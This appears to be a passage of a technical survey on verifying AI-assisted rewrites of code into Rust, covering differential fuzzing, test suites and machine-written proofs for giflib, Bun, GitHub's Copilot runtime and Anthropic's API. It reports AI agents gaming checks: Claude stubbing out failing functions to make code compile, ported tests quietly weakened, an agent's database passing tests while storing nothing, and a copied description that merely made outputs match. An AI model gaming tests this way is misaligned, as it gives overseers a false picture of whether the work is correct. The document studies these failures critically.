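The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C code. One was in the image decompressor, but 何 says only that it mishandled an edge case. GIF compression replaces repeated runs of pixels with short codes, and the decoder builds a dictionary of these codes as it reads. An edge case might be a damaged file containing a code that isn't in the dictionary yet, which two decoders could reasonably handle in different ways.

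The other fault, introduced by an earlier patch, let the library write outside its allocated memory. *CVE-2026-26740*, an entry in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, describes a function that overwrites an existing block of image settings without checking the block's size. When outside researchers later reported the flaw publicly, it did not affect Google's production systems because Google had already switched them to the Rust version.

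Safe Rust code checks the length of an array before writing to it, so it can't reproduce that fault, and the two versions can't be functionally equivalent on files that trigger it. The new version can still be a refinement of the old one, since writing outside an array is undefined in C. An ordinary wrong answer may need to be kept, because other programs may have come to rely on it. Bit-for-bit agreement on real GIFs also means the Rust version had to keep any oddity of the old decoder that affected those images.

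Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in formal methods, records such decisions explicitly. Its engineers copied some file-parsing code out of the Linux kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust, and tagged every deliberate difference from the original. A differential fuzzer then runs both versions on the same input and compares the results. The engineers were careful not to simplify the C code as they extracted it. The kernel code counts the items in its input to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads them into that memory, and a known security flaw arose because the two steps could be inconsistent. If the test had reserved plenty of memory instead, the comparison would not have revealed the flaw.

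For some programs, users don't need a translation's output to be identical to the original's. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fuzzing for Porting Programs* (2025) describes an earlier AI translation of Zopfli, a compression library, that gave the same output as the C version on every input tried. A previous project, Syzygy, had produced a version that compressed files correctly, but its output differed from the C version's. Either translation would satisfy someone who only wants to recover the original file. But identical output is much easier to check for automatically, and the check also catches changes that make the compressed files larger.

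### The human work on giflib

Engineers still had to correct Gemini's handling of pointers, especially where Rust code exchanges data with C programs. A C pointer doesn't record which part of the program must free the memory it points to, but Rust code has to make this explicit. Comparing images is a poor way to check for mistakes in this, since a program can free the same memory twice or never free it and still produce the right picture. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

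According to 何, the Rust version ran about as fast as the C one, and Google could stop decoding images in isolated processes, which reduced the longest delays. Those processes had limited the damage a malicious image could do. Without them, security depends more on Rust's guarantees, which don't fully cover the interface with C. Code that follows a pointer supplied by a C program has to be marked "unsafe", because the Rust compiler can't check that the pointer is valid.

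### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. It was written mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, translated the 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at once. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

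Sumner asked for a close translation that kept the structure of the Zig code. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code compiled without errors, but the reviewers noticed that Rust would free some memory while a system library was still using it. When Sumner asked Claude to get everything to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, so he had to tell the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

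The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run on either version. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms. He made sure that the tests were really running, and he didn't skip or delete any of them.

One test failed at first because it treated a limit of the old version as correct behaviour. It gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun returned an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully.

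### The regressions that Bun's tests missed

Sumner later counted 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A simplified version of one example is:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);  // Rust
```

The function adds a file to a list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Zig always calls the function, even in builds that don't check the result. Rust removes the entire line, including the call, from release builds. So the feature worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in the version meant for users.

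Another regression involved text stored in two-byte units. If the text had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last byte and the new version crashed. Differential fuzzing would probably have found this quickly, because a generator that chose lengths at random would pick an odd length about half the time.

The third example is much harder to find with small generated inputs. Claude had left a temporary value of 64 in the code that stores long filenames, which lowered the maximum from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also exposed an old error that let Bun write one place past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version had run without bounds checks, while the Rust version detected the error and stopped the program.

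The last is a display error. Bun marks colours in its output with short tags, and the new version processed these tags after inserting package names instead of before, so the package `oxfmt` appeared on screen as `oxfmtr`. A comparison would catch this only if the tester counted on-screen text as an observable result.

Passing the same tests also gives little evidence of memory safety. The day after the merge, a user reported on Bun's public issue tracker that the new code failed basic checks with Miri, a tool that detects undefined behaviour in Rust programs. In July, about 4% of Bun's Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", partly because Bun relies on large C and C++ libraries. By then, Miri was checking a growing part of the code.

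The team also began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. In 100 billion runs, this led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Sumner doesn't describe comparing the parsers' output with that of the Zig version. Without such a comparison, fuzzing finds crashes easily but usually misses wrong output that looks normal.

When Sumner wrote his account in July, the Rust version of Bun was available to the public only as a preview. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had been using it since 17 June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed". This is some evidence that common uses still worked, but weaker evidence about rare ones, where most of the four regressions he explains occurred. The new version was also not meant to behave exactly like the old one. By July, it fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release.

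### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub incrementally replaced the program that runs its Copilot coding agent and kept releasing new versions throughout. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. GitHub's Stephen Toub, quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), said that one developer did most of the work while the rest of the team kept adding features.

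Replacing one part at a time makes faults easier to trace. An interface between TypeScript and Rust let old and new parts run in the same program, so if a test began to fail after one part moved, the cause was probably in that part. With Bun, almost none of the new code could run until nearly all of it existed. But the 128 pull requests in the part-by-part translation still average about 6,000 lines of Rust each, a lot for a person to compare with the original. The team also kept adding features to the old version, so the behavior the new version had to match kept changing.

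GitHub relied on automated tests and human review to check that the Rust version of its Copilot runtime behaved like the old one. Toub (2026) argues in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. A coding agent is hard to shadow-test because it edits files and runs commands. A live service such as Anthropic's API, which the company moved from Python to Rust, gives more opportunity to compare both versions' answers to real requests.

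### Does passing the tests show equivalence?

An existing test suite covers what its writers thought worth checking in the old version. They may never have needed to check details that change when the program is translated into another language. For example, Bun's developers had no reason to test whether a line of code disappeared from release builds, because Zig kept it.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, describes the usual method as converting the C code to Rust and then polishing it "until the tests work". Two AI rewrites of curl in Rust appeared in 2026, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes how quickly they were written to years of curl code in the models' training data, extensive documentation and thousands of test cases. Stenberg also argues that writing the code once was never the hard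 part, because curl is the result of many decisions and much user feedback. Some of that feedback will have become tests, but not necessarily all of it.

The developers of Ladybird, a new web browser, used a stricter standard. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andreas Kling directed AI tools to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine, producing about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The translated part reads a program and turns it into simple instructions for the rest of the engine. A large public test suite already covered it, but Kling also required the old and new versions to produce identical output, byte for byte. Comparing the outputs can reveal a wrong instruction even if no test depends on its effect.

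Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often existing tests miss a change in behaviour. They asked each of six language models to rewrite the solutions to 364 Python problems from three public collections twice, once to make them faster and once to make them simpler. They told the models to return the original code if they couldn't change it safely. Of the 4,368 rewrites, 3,538 remained after the researchers removed those that timed out or didn't compile.

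They then ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 generated inputs for whole programs or 2,000 for single functions, and counted the rewrite as non-equivalent if they found a single mismatch. The share of non-equivalent rewrites ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. It was roughly 26% both for rewrites meant to simplify code and for those meant to make it faster.

| Collection | Average tests per problem | Rewrites compared | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed every existing test |
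|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (21%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (22%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22%) |
| All | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 (22%) |

The existing tests therefore missed about one in five of the rewrites that changed behaviour. An owner whose rewrite passes all the tests also needs to know the chance that it is still wrong. If the 2,605 rewrites without a mismatch all passed the existing tests, then 2,807 rewrites passed, and 202 of them (7%) changed behaviour.

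The real figure could be higher, because fuzzing also misses rare differences. If two versions disagree on one input in 10,000, then 2,000 independent inputs have an 18% chance of revealing a difference. APPS had seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed about the same share. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many APPS tests follow the same paths through the code.

The results are a poor guide to how often current models change a program's behaviour. The six models are much weaker than those used for the Bun and Copilot rewrites, and each problem has only three to 21 tests, far fewer than most large projects have. But better models don't make a test suite more complete, and they may make its gaps matter more if the mistakes that remain are mostly ones the tests don't cover.

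### Adding proof to the loop

A proof could cover the inputs that neither a test suite nor a fuzzer tries, but the two versions are in different languages, so a checker first needs them in a common form. VERT, a tool that Yang, Takashima and colleagues presented in 2024, makes two translations into Rust. For one, it compiles the old program into WebAssembly, a simple instruction format, and converts the instructions into Rust by fixed rules. The result should behave like the original but is almost unreadable, so VERT uses it only as the reference version.

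A language model meanwhile writes a readable Rust version. VERT compares the two with random tests and a bounded model checker, which unrolls loops a limited number of times and searches for an input that gives different results. If the comparison fails, the language model tries again. On 1,394 programs in the style of programming contests, VERT raised the share of Claude 2's translations that passed the random tests from 31% to 54%, and the share that passed the model checker from 1% to 42%.

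Claude 2 dates from 2023, so a current model would probably translate more programs correctly. But the checker, like Alive2, would still miss differences that appear only after more loop iterations than it checks, and contest programs are tiny compared with Bun. The check also relies on the WebAssembly compiler and the rules that turn its output into Rust being correct.

The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on larger programs through TRACTOR, short for "Translating All C to Rust". Intel's contribution, which Arvinte and Cornelius described in August 2026, includes large-scale equivalence testing. Their system gathers the context a model needs to translate each named item in the C code, such as a function. This matters in large programs because changing what one function accepts can require changes in every function that calls it.

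Concurrent programs are harder to compare because their threads may finish in a different order each time, so even the same version can give different results on the same input. A differential test could then report mismatches that are not faults, or pass only because of lucky timing. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes CLEAR, a tool under development to check whether the Rust translation of a concurrent C program is a refinement of the original. It uses a formal description of LLVM's intermediate language, which compilers can produce from both C and Rust.

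## Anthropic's move of its API from Python to Rust

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps use the company's Messages API to send text to Claude and receive replies. According to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), traffic grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and the autumn of 2026, and a Rust version would need far less processor time per request than the Python one. Claude wrote a first version of the core, the code that every request passes through, in about a week. Getting it ready for customers took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

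For many problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Anthropic calls this difference a generator–verifier gap and gives Sudoku as an example. The company found the opposite with a live service, where Claude could write the code faster than anyone could check that it was correct.

The Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、Claude APIをRustへ全面移行 CPU7割減、初版はClaudeが書く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how the checking worked. Anthropic built the API in 2023, when it did little more than forward requests to the model. By late 2025, it also had to check each request, convert it into a form the model could read, split it into tokens (short pieces of text), run safety classifiers on it, and then sort the model's output into text, reasoning and tool calls. Anthropic first tried rewriting only the code that reads the model's output in Rust. This saved 8 to 10% of processor time, but every token crossed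 between Python and Rust three times, and the company decided the saving didn't justify the added complexity.

### 98% of the tests, a quarter of the requests

In April 2026, the Rust version passed about 98% of the API's roughly 700 integration tests. When Anthropic also gave it copies of live requests, it prepared the same input for the model as the Python version did for only about a quarter of them.

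A test suite counts each test once, however common the situation it covers, and a test passes if the results its author chose to check are right. The live comparison counts requests, so a difference in something common counts many times. It also covers the whole input, including parts that no test covers. Faults that the tests miss could therefore produce the April figure. One fault in text that three-quarters of requests contain would be enough, and so would ten unrelated faults that each affect 13% of requests, since 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.25.

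Some of the differences may have been harmless, so the low match rate doesn't mean that three-quarters of customers would have received worse replies. But nobody could know which differences were harmless without finding their causes.

More tests would not have closed the gap quickly. Twenty features that can each be on or off give 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. At one second each, testing them all would take 12 days for a single model. Testers can instead cover every pair of settings with eight well-chosen tests, but a fault that needs three particular settings or depends on what the customer wrote could still go undetected.

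The tests also became weaker during the move. Anthropic's tests were tied to the Python code, unlike Bun's, which could run on either version, so they had to change with it. The company audited the ported tests and found more than 100 places where a check had become less strict. A weakened check might accept any error message where the original required a particular one.

When an AI system ports both the code and its tests, it can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by weakening the test, and the number of passing tests rises equally either way. If the April count included weakened tests, even the 98% overstated how much of the originally tested behaviour the Rust version had preserved. The running Python service was a better standard because changing the ported tests did not affect its answers.

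### An emoji and Hyrum's law

One cause of mismatches was the way the two versions wrote emoji and certain other characters. The Python version replaced them with character codes, while the Rust version left them as they were. Python's standard tool for writing JSON, a common text format for data, does this by default:

```
Python:  "Thanks \ud83d\ude42"
Rust:    "Thanks 🙂"
```

A program that parses JSON gets the same emoji from both lines, so a test that parses the data before checking it would pass. But a language model receives its input as text. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that a server combines the conversation, the instructions and the list of available tools into one long prompt. Anthropic hasn't published its exact format, but any codes left in that prompt reach the model as codes instead of emoji.

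A difference of a few bytes can change Claude's reply. A conventional program might reject unexpected input with an error, but Claude accepts almost any text, so the change would go unnoticed. The longer form can also use more tokens, the units in which Anthropic charges for text.

Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour it shows, whatever the documentation promises. Customers can depend on the character codes without knowing about them, for example if they adjusted their instructions until Claude handled customer messages well while the codes were in place. Anthropic says that users of live systems often rely on quirks the test suite doesn't cover, and that it is hard to define "correct" in a way that covers everything.

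Two programs can also depend on different details of the same reply. *Same reply, different turn* (2026), a blog post prompted by Anthropic's account, describes a small experiment with a made-up reply containing a request for the weather in Montréal. The API sends such a request in pieces, then signals that it is complete. In one trial, the signal came before the last piece. Anthropic's client software waited for the whole reply, so it still looked up Montréal. A second program read the request as soon as the signal arrived and found it empty. An engineer who tested only with Anthropic's client would conclude that the order didn't matter.

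### Running the model once for both versions

AWS could shadow-test its authorization engine by having both versions answer each request. This doesn't work for the Messages API, because Claude can give a different reply each time it receives the same input. If each version had called the model separately, their replies would have differed even with no fault in the code. Each request could also have counted twice towards the customer's bill and usage limits. Anthropic therefore ran the model once and replayed its output to the Rust version:

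```
request ─┬─ Python ── input 1 ── Claude ── output ─┬─ Python ── reply 1 ── customer
         └─ Rust ──── input 2                      └─ Rust ──── reply 2
```

The check compares input 1 with input 2 and reply 1 with reply 2. If both pairs match for every possible request and output, the two services are equivalent even though the model is random. This is because equal inputs give the same possible outputs with the same probabilities, and both versions turn any given output into the same reply. Claude has much the same role as the uninterpreted function in Godlin and Strichman's proof rule.

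The replay also made it possible to check the second stage before the first one worked. In April, most of the Rust version's inputs differed from the Python version's, so the outputs from its own calls to the model would not have been comparable. With the replay, it received exactly the same model output as the Python version.

A replay can only test what the recording preserves. In another trial in *Same reply, different turn*, the connection closed just before the reply's final marker. The client detected the missing data and reported an error when the header still gave the original length, but when the header gave the length of the shortened reply, the client treated it as complete and ran the requested function. A replay that recalculates the length from the recording would therefore make an interrupted reply look complete. This is a general risk of the method, and no one has found this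 fault in Anthropic's comparison.

### Finding faults without reading the requests

Customers' requests can contain private or confidential text. Anthropic says it did not read the requests or Claude's replies for the comparison. Its system recorded only the "shape" of each difference, meaning the stage where it occurred, its position in the text and its length. The emoji 🙂 takes up four bytes and its code 12, so each emoji would make the Rust version's text eight bytes shorter.

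The same fault tends to leave the same trace, so a program sorted the differences into groups every 10 to 30 minutes. When a new group appeared, the program alerted the coordinator, a copy of Claude. The coordinator assigned another copy to the group and opened a thread in Slack, the company's chat service, where engineers could follow the work.

The assigned agent worked in a sandbox. Since it didn't have the customer's request, it had to guess the cause from the trace and write its own request that produced the same difference. It then changed the Rust code until both versions agreed. Comparing the inputs took less than a second because it didn't require running the model, so the agent could try many ideas quickly.

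An engineer reviewed each fix before it went into the live comparison, where the trace should have disappeared if the fix was right. The live comparison matters because the agent might have guessed the wrong cause. Two different faults can each shorten the text by eight bytes, and a made-up request may reproduce one while customers are running into the other. The agent's test would then pass, but the trace would remain.

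### A matching answer that an engineer rejected

In mid-May, one of the largest remaining differences involved web search. The model's instructions include a description of each tool it can use, and the Rust version was leaving out the one for web search. Claude proposed copying the description into a file for the Rust version to read. This made the inputs match, but an engineer rejected the change because the description came from another of Anthropic's internal services. The Rust version would have to call that service before release anyway, so the team would soon throw the copy away.

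Such a copy is also correct only until somebody edits the description in the internal service. The Python version would then send the new text and the Rust version the old one. Until the description changes, no number of matching requests can show whether a program looks it up or has a copy, because the description is in effect another input to the program and the comparison covered only one value of it.

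Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts a more extreme example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times as fast, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored any data. The values in the tests followed a pattern, so the program calculated each answer instead of looking it up. Stoica and his colleagues call the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in production the "model gap", where "model" means a picture of the working environment. Anthropic had narrowed this gap by using real requests, but some of it remained because a description never changed during the comparison.

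Anthropic concluded that its comparison could show whether outputs matched, but not whether a fix was fit to release. In this case, a person made that judgement. Other teams leave more of it to AI. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, according to *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026). A reviewing model could have flagged the copied description, as Claude's reviewers flagged some of the workarounds in Bun, but it would have needed information about where the text was supposed to come from, which the comparison did not provide.

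When the engineers rejected a fix, they therefore recorded the reason and the right fix for later agents to read. In June, Claude turned about 60 review comments into draft rules, which engineers edited. One rule was to copy the Python version's behaviour exactly instead of guessing. Claude then searched the existing Rust code and found seven more places where it had guessed.

The Rust version must behave like the Python version in both the emoji case and the tool description case, though the two can seem to call for opposite policies. The Rust version's plain emoji was arguably better, but the rule required it to write the codes as before. If Anthropic wants to drop the codes, it can do so later as a separate change and measure the effect on Claude's replies. The fix for the tool description matched the text exactly but was still wrong, because fetching the current description from the internal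 service is part of the Python version's behaviour.

Anthropic kept adding features to the old Python version during the move, as GitHub did with its Copilot runtime. To keep the two versions consistent, Anthropic added an automatic check that required anyone who changed the Python code to deal with the Rust code as well.

General traffic moved to the Rust version in September without interrupting service. 日本時事新聞 reports that processor use per request fell by about 70%, compared with 8 to 10% when Anthropic had moved only one part. The median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 20% for requests from Claude Code customers.

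## Machine-written proofs for 123 libraries, and what happens when the code changes

Anthropic compared the two versions of its API instead of proving them equivalent. Such proofs used to take experts years to write, so they were practical for few projects. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs contain about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, according to a Russian news report (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

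### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

All 123 libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. A test for an image library might look like this:

```c
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  image *img = decode(data, size);
  if (img) free_image(img);
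  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer runs the test on millions of different inputs and reports any crash. The theorem makes the same demand of every input. If B is the compiled test program and M is a mathematical model of the computer, it has roughly this form:

For every input d under 64 MB, B exits normally when it runs on M with input d.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Software converted the existing tests into theorems, so people didn't have to write a specification for each library. Claude then wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel, the core that checks each step, accepted or rejected them.

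The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design. As with the seL4 binary proof, working on machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base. The libraries' owners also don't have to rewrite anything in a language designed for proofs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives similar reasons for proving the behaviour of a complete Linux program in machine code. That program was for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Claude's proof doesn't cover the machine code in an x86 build of one of the 123 libraries, but it is still good evidence about that build, since a mistake in the source code would usually affect both versions.

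The proofs also use a simplified model of the computer, in which each program runs in a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory, and contains all its library code instead of loading some of it at the start. The model includes a description of how Linux responds to the program. OpenNET notes that the model leaves out faults caused by multiple threads, loading libraries at run time, and malfunctioning hardware. The theorems cover only 239 tests, about two per library, so they don't apply to functions that those tests never call.

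While working on the proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A proof that depended on such a patch doesn't cover unpatched copies, which people may still be running. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for tests that needed no changes to the code, along with the specifications it could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

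### What freedom from crashes leaves open

Freedom from crashes is a weaker property than equivalence. If the old version never crashes, an equivalent new version doesn't either. But two versions that never crash can disagree on every input. In the example above, a new `decode` that returned no image for any file would satisfy the theorem. A proof about a patched library shows that the tested functions no longer crash, but not that the patch left the results for ordinary files unchanged. To check those results, maintainers still need a differential test or an equivalence proof.

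A test that contains an assertion can establish more. If the test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that this equals the original, the theorem means that the round trip works for every input under 64 MB. The test doesn't check that the compressed data is smaller, so a compressor that returned its input unchanged would also pass.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed a review by a second agent, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these, or 13%, described bugs that let ordinary code crash Python or corrupt its memory. A check for crashes alone would presumably have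 missed most of the 418, though most were small.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) also finds that logic bugs, in which a program breaks unwritten rules about how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

### Proofs about results

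Two parts of the Anthropic project did concern the results programs return. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, meets RFC 1950, the public standard for the zlib format. Two compressors can both meet the standard and produce different files, because it allows many encodings of the same data. But each valid file stands for exactly one piece of data, so two decompressors that meet the standard agree on every valid file, though they may treat damaged files differently.

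The other part was an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python. The team used Verus, a verifier for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows CPython's rules. But Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition, and in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Someone has to write the rules down before a proof can use them, and may get them wrong. To look for such mistakes, the team ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both this interpreter and CPython. The results matched for 99.95% of them, leaving about 850 mismatches. OpenNET says these were known edge cases. AWS had divided the work between proof and tests in the same way for its authorization engine.

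Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* reports a more direct proof of equivalence. Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

One current method for Rust programs is to translate the code into Lean and have an AI system write the proof there. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used it on eight pieces of cryptographic code. They translated some with Charon and Aeneas, the tools that REM 2.0 uses, and others with a tool called Hax. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved two theorems about a function that sets how far to shrink some data in each round of a calculation. Together they show that the function's answer never exceeds a fixed maximum or the distance left to the final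 size. Both limits matter for security, but a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy them.

Klaus and colleagues also proved a stronger result for another function, that its output equals a mathematical definition of the same operation. People had to direct that proof. The AI provers reliably split proofs into cases and handled simple arithmetic, but people still had to find the loop invariants and decide what to prove. The researchers based this assessment on only two completed theorems and some informal trials. By November, Wang and colleagues had models that could supply many loop invariants, though only for small programs.

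The pipeline's tools also needed different versions of Lean. The translators could not handle all Rust code, so Klaus and colleagues sometimes had to rewrite a function in a simpler form before translating it. A proof about the rewritten function covers the original only if the two behave the same, which also has to be checked.

In September, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that proofs have become easier to produce, so the main difficulty is now writing specifications and choosing what to model. They were responding to a report from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software kits formally, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them doesn't show whether the code is correct.

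### What a proof costs

The first proof of the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks, and a program of 18,000 instructions typically needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The comparison makes the drop in effort look larger than it was, because the seL4 proof showed that the kernel meets its specification, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash.

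Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model can try again. When the program changes, engineers are unlikely to repair 600,000 lines by hand, so the owner will probably need a model for that too.

### When the code changes

A theorem about one version doesn't apply to the next until somebody checks it again. This is especially restrictive for machine code, since a new compiler can produce different instructions from unchanged source code. seL4 has 23 lines of proof for each line of C. If an edit affected the proof in proportion, changing 100 lines of C would mean reviewing about 2,300 lines of proof. The real number could be far higher, because other parts of the proof may rely on a property that the edit breaks. Even an unrelated change can break a proof, as AWS found.

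Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a proof still works after an edit that doesn't change the program's behaviour. They took 185 small programming tasks in Lean and made five kinds of edit using fixed rules, with no language model. They kept the 458 variants that were proved in Lean to return the same result as the original for every input. They then checked each original program's proof, unchanged, against its variants.

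People wrote the proofs that came with the tasks, and three small language models trained to write proofs produced the rest. The table shows the share that still worked.

| Edit | Human proofs | Models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
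| Move one branch into a new function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Move the whole body into a new function | 2% | 10–25% |
| All edits | 48% | 59–65% |

Moving code into a new function, the edit that REM 2.0 makes in Rust, broke the most proofs. One task is a function that returns the last digit of a number. In simplified form, the edit is:

```lean
-- before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) := n % 10

-- after
def helper (n : Nat) := n % 10
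def lastDigit (n : Nat) := helper n
```

The human proof starts by replacing `lastDigit` with its definition and then simplifies the result. After the edit, the first step gives `helper n` instead of `n % 10`. The proof doesn't instruct the simplifier to expand `helper`, so the simplifier gets stuck. All but one of the 46 human proofs start by replacing the function with its definition. One model's proof of the same task survived because it let Lean work out the definitions automatically.

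Many of the broken proofs were easy to repair. Among eligible proofs that had failed after code moved into a new function, Mandiga and Li repaired 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs with edits that changed a single name in the proof. The human proofs were also meant only to show that the tasks were sound, not to survive changes. The models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than human proofs of the same tasks, but each model had proved only 26 to 31 of the 189 tasks it tried. The tasks they proved were mostly short functions without recursion, so the survival rates are a poor guide to large programs.

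An owner can also keep the guarantee without repairing the old proof. If Lean has proved that the new version returns the same result as the old one for every input, and the old result always meets the specification, then the new result does too. Combining the two proofs would take one short extra step. Mandiga and Li left the equality proofs out of this test because they wanted to know whether the old proof would still work by itself. For every variant that moved code into a new function, Lean could prove equality just by expanding the definitions, even though most of the old proofs had failed.

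This shortcut requires an equality proof. The automatic search found one for 50 of the 122 programs with swapped operands. Nearly all the others were recursive, and the search could not construct the induction that such proofs often need. For a bug fix or a new feature, there is no equality to prove, so the owner has to change the specification and prove the affected parts again.

Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes generating the specification from the old program. Its tool, rocq-dove, takes code written in Rocq and automatically produces a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. A model then writes both the translation and the proof. Theorem argues that this will also help with larger programs, because much of the work on a new feature is transforming existing features without changing their behaviour.

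### Two faults in a verified version of zlib

Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under 1 GB returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes asking Claude to find bugs in the code after removing the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not know it came with proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of about 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the application's own code, but found two faults that the proofs did not cover.

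One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A ZIP file records how much data it contains, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without comparing the number with the file's real size. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

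The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs use for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, and it calculates that sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum overflows, as in the midpoint calculation, and wraps around to 23. The program then reads the file into a block that is far too small and overwrites the memory after it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 available in April 2026, and a fix was pending when the author described it.

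The theorem about compression could not have revealed either fault, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while an attacker can supply any file. It also assumes that the runtime is correct. A proof like the ones for the 239 tests would have to cover the runtime too, because the runtime is part of the compiled program.

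## Updates to trained models

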